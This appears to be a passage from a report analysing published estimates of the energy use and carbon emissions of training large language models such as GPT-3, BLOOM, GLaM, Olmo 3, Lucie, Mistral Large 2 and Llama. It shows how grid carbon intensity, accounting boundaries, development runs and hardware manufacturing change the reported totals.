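GPT-3 ÷ BLOOM: 3.0 (energy) × 7.5 (carbon intensity) ≈ 22

In both comparisons, the carbon intensity of the grid explains more of the difference in emissions than the amount of energy used. The ratios are only approximate, because the three figures cover different equipment and are based on different accounting for clean electricity.

### GPT-3's measured energy and assumed grid

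OpenAI published the amount of computation for GPT-3. It later told Patterson and colleagues how fast its GPUs had run, how much power they had drawn and what the data centre's PUE was. The 2021 paper combines these inputs:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs ÷ (24.6 × 10¹² FLOPs/s × 3,600) = 3.546 million GPU-hours

3.546 million h × 330 W × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh

1,287 MWh × 0.429 t/MWh = 552 t

The energy figure is fairly reliable, because OpenAI measured the speed and power itself. The calculation may omit time that the GPUs lost to crashes and restarts, unless OpenAI's average speed already reflects it.

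The carbon figure is weaker because Patterson and colleagues did not know which Microsoft data centre OpenAI had used, so they assumed the 2020 average for the American grid. In their 2022 article, they leave out this uncertainty and state that the energy mix "matched the U.S. data center average".

Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, compared 16 regions of Microsoft's cloud and found average carbon intensities from 0.200 to 0.755 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At those values, GPT-3's training would have emitted between 260 and 970 tonnes. This range is only a rough guide, because Dodge and colleagues used marginal carbon intensity, which describes the power stations that respond to extra demand, while the 552-tonne estimate uses the average for all power stations.

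### GLaM's savings

*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports a measured 326 watts per TPU, including its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.11. Training took 144 chip-years, or about 51 days on 1,024 chips. Together, these figures give 456 megawatt-hours.

GLaM's carbon intensity of 0.088 includes a credit for clean electricity Google bought, while GPT-3's 0.429 includes no credit for any purchases by Microsoft. The 4.9-fold difference therefore reflects both the grids and the accounting. If both models had run at the American average carbon intensity, GLaM's training would have emitted 196 tonnes, and only the 2.8-fold difference in energy would remain.

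It would be natural to attribute that 2.8 to GLaM's design, since the model uses only 8% of its parameters on each token. But Du and colleagues' figures imply that GLaM's training took slightly more computation than GPT-3's. GLaM needs 180 billion operations to process a token, against 350 billion for GPT-3. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because of the backward pass, and Google trained GLaM on 600 billion tokens:

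180 × 10⁹ × 3 × 600 × 10⁹ = 3.24 × 10²³ FLOPs

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. GLaM was trained on twice as many but needed half the computation for each, so the two runs took about the same total computation. GLaM's full run used less energy because it used less electricity per operation, 1.4 kilowatt-hours per 10¹⁸ FLOPs instead of 4.1. Du and colleagues attribute the saving to the sparse design, the TPU v4 and Google's software that divides a model among chips.

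The extra training bought a better model. Across 29 language tests, GLaM averaged 62.7 without any worked examples in the prompt, while GPT-3 averaged 56.9. According to Patterson and colleagues, GLaM would have needed about half as much energy merely to match GPT-3. Du and colleagues give figures for a similar point, 280 billion tokens, when the run had used 213 megawatt-hours and emitted 18.7 tonnes. New arithmetic from these numbers separates the contributions:

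| GPT-3 compared with | Less computation | Less energy per operation | Lower carbon intensity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM, full run | 0.97 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 14 |
| GLaM after 280 billion tokens | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 30 |

GLaM therefore needed about half the computation for roughly equal quality. Some of that saving may come from the training text rather than from sparsity, since Du and colleagues found that text quality matters even for models of this size.

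### How sparse models reduce computation

GPT-3 and BLOOM are dense models, which use every parameter on every token. GLaM is a mixture of experts. In every other layer, Google replaced the Transformer's feed-forward network with 64 separate networks called experts. A small gating network scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the two with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted average of their results.

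Each token uses two of the 64 experts, or 3%, but 8% of the parameters are active because every token also passes through the layers that aren't split into experts. A sparse model needs less computation but no less memory, because the chips still have to store all 1.2 trillion parameters.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of adding experts to a smaller model. Going from one expert per layer to 256 raised the number of total parameters from 1.7 billion to 105 billion, but the number active per token rose only from 1.7 billion to 1.9 billion. Computation per token hardly changed, and accuracy generally improved.

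Google's GShard, a translation model from 2020, is even sparser. It has 619 billion parameters but activates only 0.25% of them, or about 1.5 billion, for each token. Patterson and colleagues report that training it used 24.1 megawatt-hours and emitted 4.8 tonnes at the grid average, or 4.3 after credit for clean electricity. GPT-3 has less than a third as many parameters, but its training used 53 times as much energy because it needed 24 times as many operations and each took more than twice as much energy. GShard only translates, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much energy a sparse general-purpose model would need.

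A fairer comparison is with a dense translation model of 2.3 billion parameters, which took about ten times as much computation to train as GShard and translated less well. But the dense model uses only about 1.5 times as many parameters per token, so most of the tenfold difference must come from something else, such as the amount of training each model received.

The length of training also explains why sparse models can differ greatly in the energy used to train them. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters and activates about as many per token as GShard, but training it used 179 megawatt-hours, more than seven times as much as training GShard.

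### BLOOM's energy and the 520 megawatt-hours

BLOOM came out of a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers, who trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The model handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, published first as a preprint in 2022, started with the electricity of the GPUs alone:

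1,082,990 GPU-hours × 400 W = 433 MWh

433 MWh × 0.057 t/MWh = 24.7 t

The GPU-hours are known, but the researchers could not track the actual power draw throughout the run. They used the A100's rated power, 400 watts, because the GPUs were busy nearly all the time. The carbon intensity is low because the figure is for France, where nuclear plants generate most of the electricity.

GPT-3's 1,287 megawatt-hours cover the whole server and the data centre's cooling, so comparing them with BLOOM's 433 exaggerates the difference. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat tried to correct for this in a table of large models, but made a mistake in the row for GPT-3. They correctly list its emissions before PUE as 502 tonnes, but the energy figure they give, 1,287 megawatt-hours, already includes PUE. The matching figure would be 1,170 megawatt-hours.

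For BLOOM, the same table applies a PUE of 1.2 and gives 30 tonnes. This explains the different figures in *Misinformation by Omission*, where Luccioni and colleagues list BLOOM at 520 megawatt-hours and 30 tonnes:

433 MWh × 1.2 = 520 MWh

520 MWh × 0.057 t/MWh = 29.6 t

So both pairs of numbers describe the same run, and neither is a new measurement. When PUE is included for both models, GPT-3's emissions are 19 times BLOOM's instead of 22 times.

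### Idle equipment and manufacturing

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat considered PUE too narrow because it leaves out the electricity that servers use just by being switched on. They measured the power drawn by the part of Jean Zay that had trained BLOOM. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Switching the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kilowatts, and training the model added another 109, for a total of 200.

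"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model" counts the 91 kilowatts drawn before any computation as idle consumption. Over the whole training run, this came to 257 megawatt-hours and 14.6 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, which the paper adds to the 24.7 tonnes it estimates for the electricity the GPUs used in training.

This addition probably counts some electricity twice. At their rated 400 watts, BLOOM's 384 GPUs would draw 154 kilowatts, and that rating covers everything a GPU uses, including what it would draw when idle. Adding 91 kilowatts gives 245, well above the 200 that the researchers measured. If the measurement is typical of the run, the total is:

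200 kW × 2,820 h = 564 MWh

564 MWh × 0.057 t/MWh = 32 t

The simple PUE calculation, at 30 tonnes, comes closer to this than the 39 tonnes from adding the two parts.

For manufacturing, the last item, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat assumed 2,500 kilograms of emissions per server, based on a similar model from the same manufacturer. Nvidia had published no figure for its GPUs, so they used a low estimate of 150 kilograms each. They spread these emissions over six years at 85% use. BLOOM's share was 11.2 tonnes, with 7.6 from the servers and 3.6 from the GPUs. That is about 0.010 kilograms per GPU-hour, close to the 0.013 that Morrison and colleagues later estimated. BLOOM's total omits network switches and cooling equipment.

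The table follows BLOOM's total as the boundary widens. The row with the measured power is new arithmetic:

| What the figure covers | Energy (MWh) | CO2e (t) | GPT-3's 552 t ÷ BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs at rated power | 433 | 24.7 | 22 |
| The same, with a PUE of 1.2 | 520 | 29.6 | 19 |
| Whole system at measured power | 564 | 32 | 17 |
| GPUs at rated power, plus idle consumption | 690 | 39.3 | 14 |
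| The same, plus manufacturing | 690 | 50.5 | – |

The published total roughly doubles, from 24.7 to 50.5 tonnes. Correcting for the double counting would lower the higher figure to about 43 tonnes. The last row has no ratio because GPT-3's figure leaves out manufacturing. None of these rows includes development runs, and according to *BLOOM* (2022), the final run caused only about 37% of the project's emissions from computing.

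Manufacturing makes up 22% of BLOOM's total, but would make up only about 4% on the average American grid.

The measured power best matches what the GPT-3 estimate covers. On that basis, GPT-3 used 2.3 times as much energy as BLOOM. The rest of the difference in emissions comes from GPT-3's electricity grid, which emitted 7.5 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour. The two models are almost the same size, so the energy difference probably comes mainly from BLOOM's newer GPUs. Training took 3.5 million GPU-hours on V100s for GPT-3 and 1.1 million on A100s for BLOOM.

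### The same job in a different place

Comparing models on a common grid can reverse their order. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, cites 27 tonnes for BLOOM and 82 for OPT, a Meta model of nearly the same size. Meta's researchers then applied the same carbon intensity to both models, using the American average, which they put at 0.385 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. This gives about 180 tonnes for BLOOM and 140 for OPT. BLOOM had used more electricity, but its grid emitted a quarter as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as OPT's.

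A wrong assumption about location can cause just as large an error. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) applies one estimation method to many models and gets 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80. The paper attributes the difference to its assumptions about the training location and the electricity mix. Even with the highest energy figure in the table above, 220 tonnes would imply a grid more than five times as carbon-intensive as the French one.

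Location also matters within a single company. Patterson and colleagues list grid averages from 0.201 to 0.545 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for the Google data centres that trained five models between 2018 and 2020. After reading drafts of the 2021 paper, some of their co-workers moved the training of a large language model to a cleaner data centre.

Dodge and colleagues isolated the effect of location by holding the training job fixed, whereas the comparisons above involve different models or recalculated totals. They recorded the electricity that GPUs used while training 11 models, then calculated what each job would have emitted in each of the 16 Microsoft regions, using marginal carbon intensities for every five minutes of 2020. Training a small version of BERT for 36 hours on eight V100s used 37 kilowatt-hours, which would have emitted about 7 kilograms in the cleanest region and 26 in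 the dirtiest, a factor of 3.7. Within a region, emissions varied little from month to month.

Their largest job was a language model with 6.1 billion parameters, which they trained for eight days on 256 A100s before stopping at 13% of the full run. They estimated that finishing it would have taken 103.5 megawatt-hours and emitted between 21 and 78 tonnes, depending on the region. These figures omit cooling and everything in the server except the GPUs, so the true totals would be higher, but the ratio between regions would be about the same.

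### The same job at a different hour

Carbon intensity also changes during the day. Patterson and colleagues report in their 2022 article that Google's data centre in Chile had a high share of carbon-free electricity from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. in 2020 but not at night, while Iowa had strong winds around the clock.

Dodge and colleagues found that starting a six-hour job in the central United States at midnight instead of 6 a.m. could raise its emissions by up to 8%. Choosing the best start time in the next 24 hours could cut the emissions of a job shorter than half an hour by over 30% in several regions, and by up to 80% in one on the American west coast, where carbon intensity varied unusually widely. For the eight-day run, the best start time reduced emissions by less than 1.5% in every region, because a long job runs through hours of both high and low carbon intensity whenever it starts.

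Pausing a long run when electricity is dirty can reduce its emissions. If the eight-day job could take up to twice as long, pausing would cut its emissions by an average of 11% across the regions and by about 25% in the best one. Dodge and colleagues assumed that pausing adds no overhead and that the scheduler has perfect forecasts of carbon intensity, so real savings on long runs would be smaller. Pausing also delays the model and may leave expensive chips unused.

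Moving the work between places as well as hours can save far more. Wiesner, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows*, trained a language model with 561 million parameters only when a grid had surplus wind or solar power. Grid operators curtail, or deliberately cut, renewable generation when it exceeds what the grid can use, so a computer running then can use electricity that would otherwise be wasted.

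The researchers used three clusters of four A100s and assigned each to a region. They counted a region as in surplus when its marginal carbon intensity fell below 0.1 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. When only one region was in surplus, its cluster trained alone. When two were, their clusters trained on different text and averaged their parameters every ten minutes. Training stopped when no region was in surplus.

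| | Time (hours) | Energy (kWh) | CO2 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region throughout | 17.8 | 36.0 | 11.4 to 27.1 |
| Following surplus power | 14.6 | 37.7 | 1.38 |

Emissions fell to 5–12% of those from training in one region, although the run used slightly more electricity. It finished sooner because two clusters sometimes ran at the same time, and the model's quality was about the same. When training stayed in one region, the choice of region alone changed emissions by a factor of 2.4.

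Wiesner and colleagues chose regions with frequent power surpluses, in California, Texas and South Australia, and call the selection "optimistic". They also included Germany, which had no surplus during the test. The clusters were not necessarily in the regions assigned to them. The researchers replayed grid data that began on 11 January 2026, so the experiment tested the training system under real grid conditions without drawing any surplus power.

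The 1.38-kilogram figure also depends on marginal accounting, which gives very low emissions when extra demand would use power that would otherwise go unused. BLOOM's 25 tonnes and GPT-3's 552 tonnes are based on average carbon intensities, so the saving in this experiment is not directly comparable with the differences between those models.

Scaling the method up would be difficult. Even for this small model, combining the clusters' work and restarting took nearly two minutes of every ten-minute round. Other researchers have trained models of up to 7 billion parameters across separate sites, but GPT-3 is 25 times larger. For now, a developer of a very large model can cut emissions much more by choosing a clean grid at the start than by choosing what hours to train.

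## OLMo, Lucie and Mistral Large 2, and what counts as training

A clean grid lowers a model's emissions, but the published figure also depends on which work the developer counts. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, emitted 647 tonnes in the final training runs of Olmo 3, its 2025 family of open language models. Making the whole family emitted 4,251 tonnes. Both figures are sound and come from the same study.

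### The first OLMo account

The institute had published a similar account of its earlier models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covered models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. For each run, the researchers measured the GPUs' power on one server more than once a second and multiplied it by the number of servers. Frequent readings helped because power fell from over 600 watts per GPU to about 100 whenever the program saved a copy of the model. The researchers then applied each site's PUE and carbon intensity. Most runs took place at a data centre in Texas, where the carbon intensity was 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

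| | Energy (MWh) | CO2e (t) | Water (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 913 | 312 | 1.92 |
| 813 development runs | 459 | 159 | 0.84 |
| Manufacturing | – | 22 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | **1,372** | **493** | **2.77** |

Power stations consumed nearly all the water while generating the electricity, since the data centre's closed cooling loop evaporates none. The totals are lower bounds because the researchers measured only the GPUs, not the rest of each server.

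Even here, the line between final and development runs is partly a matter of choice. The final runs include six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development would move about 29 tonnes from the first row to the second and raise development's share of operational emissions from 34% to 40%.

Development emitted about half as much as the final runs, or about a third of the total. This share is easy to misquote. The 2026 study of Olmo 3 gives it as about 50% of total compute, even though Jacob Morrison and Emma Strubell worked on both papers.

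### Olmo 3 and the multiplier

The 82% figure for development comes from that second study, in which Morrison and colleagues cover the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter sizes of Olmo 3. Each size has an ordinary version that follows instructions and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before it answers. The researchers measured GPU power as before, but also allowed for the power used by the rest of the server.

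| Part of the project | GPU-hours (millions) | CO2e (t) | Running total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1.49 | 647 | 1.0 |
| Development runs | 6.85 | 2,757 | 5.3 |
| Generating training data | 4.87 | 675 | 6.3 |
| Manufacturing | – | 172 | 6.6 |

Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours in the first two rows, which gives a multiplier for the final runs:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.822) = 5.6

The multiplier for emissions is slightly lower, at 5.3, because development runs drew a little less power per GPU. Including generated data and manufacturing raises it to 6.6. A multiplier quoted for Olmo 3 is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which of the three is meant.

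The 675 tonnes for generated data are the least certain part. The institute used another model to write training examples on Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee, and the researchers assumed that each half of its two-part chips drew an average of 200 watts. Their result matches a calculation using the PUE and carbon intensity of the Texas data centre, so they apparently applied those values to Frontier as well.

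Morrison and colleagues write that the project emitted roughly eight times as much as the earlier OLMo models because the models were larger and the development process was more complex. Part of the increase comes from the new factor of 1.74 that accounts for the rest of the server. Applying the same factor to the 2025 figures would raise the earlier total to about 840 tonnes and reduce the ratio to five.

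### Where the development hours went

The researchers also broke down the GPU-hours by stage. After pretraining, the institute trained the models further on selected text (mid-training), on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation). In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones.

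| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% | 12 |
| **Total** | **8,335,000** | **1,485,000** | **82.2%** | **5.6** |

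Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth in development to the added stages, each of which needs its own experiments, but this explains only part of the growth. Pretraining and mid-training account for three-quarters of the development hours, and development makes up about twice as large a share of pretraining alone as of the whole 2025 project.

Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to separate from inference, because the model generates answers as it trains. The thinking models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy used in the stages specific to the 32-billion-parameter thinking model. Those stages used 17 times as much energy as the equivalent stages for the ordinary version. The chips that adjusted the parameters spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers.

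During the thinking model's reinforcement learning, the chips that adjusted the parameters processed 18.7 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the 6 trillion in pretraining, but the stage used 7% as much energy as pretraining did. An outsider who estimated training energy from tokens and parameters would therefore miss most of the energy used in this stage.

### Why one multiplier can't serve for every model

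Other projects have very different multipliers. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) covers a family of Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters, built by institutions in Abu Dhabi and Paris. The workshop paper predates the first OLMo study by three years.

Lakim and colleagues estimate Noor's electricity use at 59.1 megawatt-hours. The main training accounts for 41.6 of these and experiments for 10.7, with the rest divided between collecting, processing and storing data and the researchers' own computers. Everything outside the main training makes up 30% of the electricity and 35% of the emissions, which also include international flights. The estimate leaves out hardware manufacturing. The project was still under way, and the main training figure was calculated from model size and token count, so the final shares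 may have been different.

At the other extreme, final training took less than 4% of the computing for Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai that holds spoken conversations in real time. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) obtained logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi's new components, plus totals for the language model underneath. The whole project took about 3 million GPU-hours and emitted 319 tonnes, including manufacturing.

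| Project | Final training's share | Basis | Project ÷ final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 65% | Emissions, including travel | 1.5 |
| OLMo, 2025 study | 66% | Operational emissions | 1.5 |
| BLOOM | 37% | Emissions from computing | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | GPU-hours | 5.6 |
| Moshi | under 4% | GPU-hours | over 25 |

López-Rauhut and colleagues think novelty explains much of the difference. Developers of ordinary language models can use years of published results to predict a large model's performance from small experiments. Kyutai had fewer such results for speech, so it had to run more of its experiments at full scale. Within Moshi, the multiplier was about 6.5 for the conventional language model and about 40 for the main speech model.

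Kyutai was also a new laboratory, so its logs cover nearly all its preparation. An established developer starts with code and knowledge from earlier projects, whose emissions it counted elsewhere or never counted. A low multiplier can therefore mean that the research was efficient or only that the accounting started late.

Some of Moshi's computing was not needed to produce the model. Ablations and safety analyses took 11% of the total, about three times as much as final training. This work supported the scientific paper and the public release, and Kyutai did most of it after the model was finished. Whether it counts as "training Moshi" depends on whether the product is taken to be a working model or a published piece of research.

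### Whether outsiders can check development runs

Patterson and colleagues (2021) accept that the final run does not include all the energy and emissions of developing a model, but they doubt that others could verify a developer's account of the preliminary work. They cite the history of computer benchmarks, where companies had less opportunity to manipulate results once they had to publish enough information for others to reproduce them. They would therefore like papers to report the energy and emissions of the final run in enough detail to check.

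Such a check is possible for Olmo 3. By the standard rule, pretraining the larger model on 6 trillion tokens should take about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Morrison and colleagues report 1.05 million H100-hours for it, which implies a utilisation of 31%, near the low end of the usual range. A tenth of those hours would have required the chips to run at three times their peak speed. The 2.8 million hours of pretraining experiments can't be checked this way, because the study does not list the model size and token count for each experiment.

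Morrison and colleagues reply that leaving out development hides most of the impact. They ask developers to report at least a multiplier, and offer their own accounts as proof that detailed reporting is practical. They also cite an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10–23% of research computing costs at three large AI companies, which would mean a multiplier between about 4 and 10.

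This estimate supports the general point but does not confirm the figure for Olmo 3, because it measures spending across whole companies, including work on models they never released. Morrison and colleagues add that experiments tend to run at lower utilisation than final runs, and conclude that development's share would be even larger if measured in operations. It should instead be smaller, because chips at lower utilisation perform fewer operations per hour.

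The two positions are closer than they look. Patterson and colleagues included research and development when they measured Google's machine-learning energy use in 2022. They also hoped that researchers would study whole projects and find rules of thumb for estimating a total from the final run, but no such rule is likely to work when measured multipliers range from 1.5 to more than 25.

Publishing the logs would partly answer the objection, and López-Rauhut and colleagues have put Moshi's online. A developer could still omit runs from a log, which would make the total too low, but it would be closer to the truth than a final-run figure, which leaves out all emissions from development. It makes sense to publish both figures separately, because the final-run figure is better for estimating the emissions from training the same model again, while the project total shows how much creating it emitted.

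### Lucie 7B and the equipment behind a run

Drawing the boundary also means deciding how much of the equipment to include. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) includes far more than most studies. Lucie is a French-led multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, trained in about three months on the H100 section of Jean Zay, the French supercomputer earlier used to train BLOOM.

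The account begins with data preparation. Splitting the text into 2.3 trillion tokens the model could read took 383 hours on 40 processor cores and emitted less than 20 kilograms.

For the training itself, Léobet and colleagues added up a year's emissions from the whole H100 section and divided them by the 11.39 million GPU-hours that it supplies:

417.5 t ÷ 11.39 million GPU-hours = 36.7 g per GPU-hour

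574,564 GPU-hours × 36.7 g = 21.1 t

Lucie's share of each item follows from its 5% of the hours:

| Source | H100 section (t per year) | Lucie (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Making servers and GPUs, over 10 years | 74.8 | 3.8 |
| Making storage, over 9 years | 60.1 | 3.0 |
| Making power equipment, over 25 years | 10.7 | 0.5 |
| Making the cooling system, over 20 years | 30.6 | 1.5 |
| Refrigerant leaks and emergency diesel | 18.0 | 0.9 |
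| Electricity | 223.5 | 11.3 |

Léobet and colleagues attribute 46% of emissions to manufacturing and 54% to operation. Their manufacturing total includes emissions from refrigerant and diesel, which come from operation. Without those, the embodied share is 42%. This is still far above Olmo 3's 4%, mainly because the French electricity emitted only 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, about a fifteenth of the Texas figure.

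The total is sensitive to assumptions that the measurements can't settle. The first row below is the published result, and the others change one input at a time:

| Change | Lucie (t) | Manufacturing, leaks and diesel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 46% |
| Servers and GPUs last 4 years, as assumed for Olmo 3 | 27 | 58% |
| French carbon intensity of 57 g/kWh, as used for BLOOM | 39 | 25% |
| Olmo 3's carbon intensity of 332 g/kWh | 182 | 5% |

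The ten-year life reflects the centre's practice of using GPUs intensively for about six years and then moving them to lighter work. Four years may be more realistic for a company that replaces its chips quickly. The 164-kilogram figure for making an H100 comes from Nvidia, and Léobet and colleagues warn that it covers only part of the process.

Lucie's estimate covers a wide range of equipment, but its GPU-hours include only the documented training campaign, not earlier failed runs and experiments. Multipliers from other projects would put the full figure anywhere between about 32 tonnes and more than 500, so applying one of them would tell us little.

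Estimates of water use have the same problem. Léobet and colleagues report 76,000 litres for Lucie, all for on-site cooling, while the OLMo studies count almost only water used by power stations. The power stations that supplied Lucie's training would have used about another 450,000 litres, at the rate Léobet and colleagues cite for French electricity.

### Mistral Large 2, where training and use are one number

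In July 2025, the French company Mistral AI published a life-cycle assessment of its language model Mistral Large 2, made with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. Two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 20,400 tonnes for "the environmental footprint of training", but adds in the same sentence that the model generated these impacts "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage".

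The accompanying chart confirms that the figure covers more than training. In *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, a post about the study, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison points out that the chart combines training and inference into one item, which accounts for 85.5% of the emissions. That is about 17,400 tonnes, and Mistral did not publish how much of that came from training.

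The 18-month period is also puzzling because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before January 2025. The period may include development work or the use of earlier models, but the published description does not include an explanation.

Mistral gives a figure for inference, 1.14 grams for a 400-token response from its assistant. A billion such responses would emit 1,140 tonnes, or about 6% of the total, and 15 billion would account for the whole combined item. Without the number of responses, nobody outside the company can work out the training part.

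The 20,400 tonnes therefore can't be compared with the 647 tonnes for Olmo 3 or the 21 for Lucie. Mistral AI's accounting is otherwise thorough, as it uses location-based emissions and includes hardware manufacturing. The company recommends that developers calculate inference's share of a model's life-cycle impact, which would make its own figure usable for comparison, but it suggests that publishing that share be optional.

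### Sharing training emissions among later uses

Mistral's total at least raises a sensible question, which is how much of a model's training each use of it should carry. Researchers at Amazon discuss this in a July 2026 paper. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, start from the method that accountants use for equipment:

training emissions per request = training emissions ÷ requests over the model's lifetime

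If people sent Olmo 3 a billion requests before they stopped using it, each request's share of the training emissions would be 0.65 grams counting only the final runs, or 4.3 grams counting the whole project. For comparison, Mistral's assistant emits 1.14 grams in producing a response, so whether training or use appeared to matter more would depend on what was counted. With 100 billion requests, the shares would fall to 0.0065 and 0.043 grams, both small compared with the emissions from use.

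Bashir and colleagues did a similar calculation for a hypothetical large model whose final run used 45,000 megawatt-hours. The table gives training's share of the emissions per request, and the wider boundary makes training emissions about five times as large:

| Requests per day | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 94% | 99% | 5 |
| 100 million | 63% | 89% | 26 |
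| 2.5 billion | 6% | 25% | 19 |
| 10 billion | 2% | 8% | 6 |

The choice of what counts as training makes the most difference for models with moderate use. For a very popular model, an error in forecasting its lifetime requests matters more.

That forecast is hard to make. The commercial and open models that Bashir and colleagues list stayed in service for 13 to 25 months, and a developer can't know when a competitor will release something better. The researchers suggest starting with a cautious estimate, revising it as usage data arrives and making a final calculation when the developer retires the model. If the model served fewer requests than expected, the leftover emissions have to be spread over the requests it did serve.

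A one-word classification and a long conversation also each count as one request, although the energy they use on the same model can differ by a factor of 6 to 25. Counting tokens is fairer for text but doesn't work for images, and counting chip time is fairer still but harder to forecast. Bashir and colleagues conclude that two defensible reports on one model could differ by more than a factor of 100. Their factors are 5 for the boundary, 6 to 25 for the unit and 2 for the lifetime, which multiply to between 60 and 250, so the difference exceeds 100 only if the unit factor is above 10.

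Emissions from training an open model can be counted more than once. If every company that uses Meta's Llama 3 reported the model's full training emissions, the same tonnes would be counted thousands of times, but if none did, they might not be reported at all. Olmo 3 has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the ordinary and thinking versions of each size share a base model. Counting the base model's full emissions for each version would give 1,254 tonnes for the final runs, nearly twice the 647 tonnes they emitted.

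One solution is for only the original developer to report training emissions, while later users report emissions from their own adaptation and inference. This avoids double counting and needs no forecast, but a user's report would then omit part of the emissions behind the service. Another solution is for the developer to publish how much of the training emissions to assign to each download or request. This gives users a fuller figure but depends on the model's lifetime use, which nobody can observe for an open model. Bashir and colleagues report that neither solution has become a convention.

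## Meta's Llama figures and attempts to reproduce them

Meta has published emissions for every generation of its open Llama language models, which few large developers have done. Most of the figures are in model cards, the descriptions that developers post alongside their models. Meta lists the GPU-hours, the GPU's rated power and the resulting tonnes:

| Release | GPU-hours (millions) | GPU and rated power | CO2e (t) | CO2e per MWh at rated power (t) |
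|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, four sizes (2023) | 3.31 | A100, 400 W or 350 W | 539 | 0.424 |
| Llama 3, two sizes (April 2024) | 7.7 | H100, 700 W | 2,290 | 0.425 |
| Llama 3.1, three sizes (July 2024) | 39.3 | H100, 700 W | 11,390 | 0.414 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (2025) | 7.38 | H100, 700 W | 1,999 | 0.387 |

The last column was calculated for this report by dividing the emissions by the electricity the GPUs would use at their rated power. The other figures come from the paper *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's model cards for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 8B (the latter covers the whole Llama 3.1 family), and NVIDIA's copy of the Llama 4 card.

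Training the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters took 30.84 million GPU-hours and emitted 8,930 tonnes, most of the Llama 3.1 total. Llama 4 emitted less than a fifth as much as the Llama 3.1 family, mainly because it took less than a fifth of the GPU-hours. Llama 4 Scout is a sparse model that uses only 17 billion parameters on each token.

### Recomputing the figures

The formula in *LLaMA*, with a PUE of 1.1 and a carbon intensity of 0.385 tonnes per megawatt-hour, reproduces the older figures almost exactly. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2:

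1,720,320 h × 400 W = 688 MWh

688 MWh × 1.10 = 757 MWh

757 MWh × 0.385 t/MWh = 291.4 t

Meta's figure is 291.42 tonnes. The text of the Llama 2 paper says that the calculation leaves out cooling, but the caption to its table says that the power figures allow for PUE. The match with Meta's figure settles this contradiction in favour of the caption.

The same formula gives 1,897 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta rounds to 1,900. Meta kept the average American carbon intensity of 0.385 that it had used to compare the first Llama models with BLOOM and OPT, so its totals for Llama 2 and Llama 3 are based on an average American grid rather than the grids that supplied its data centres.

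Training the largest Llama 3.1 model would have used 21,588 megawatt-hours at the rated power, before any allowance for PUE. The old formula would give 9,143 tonnes, 2% above the published 8,930, so Meta must have changed the PUE, the carbon intensity or both. The model card lists neither, and its methodology link leads to Google's 2022 paper forecasting that training emissions would shrink. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mrchrisadams (2024) asked whether this was the right paper. Someone pointed him to the Llama 2 paper, but nobody from Meta replied.

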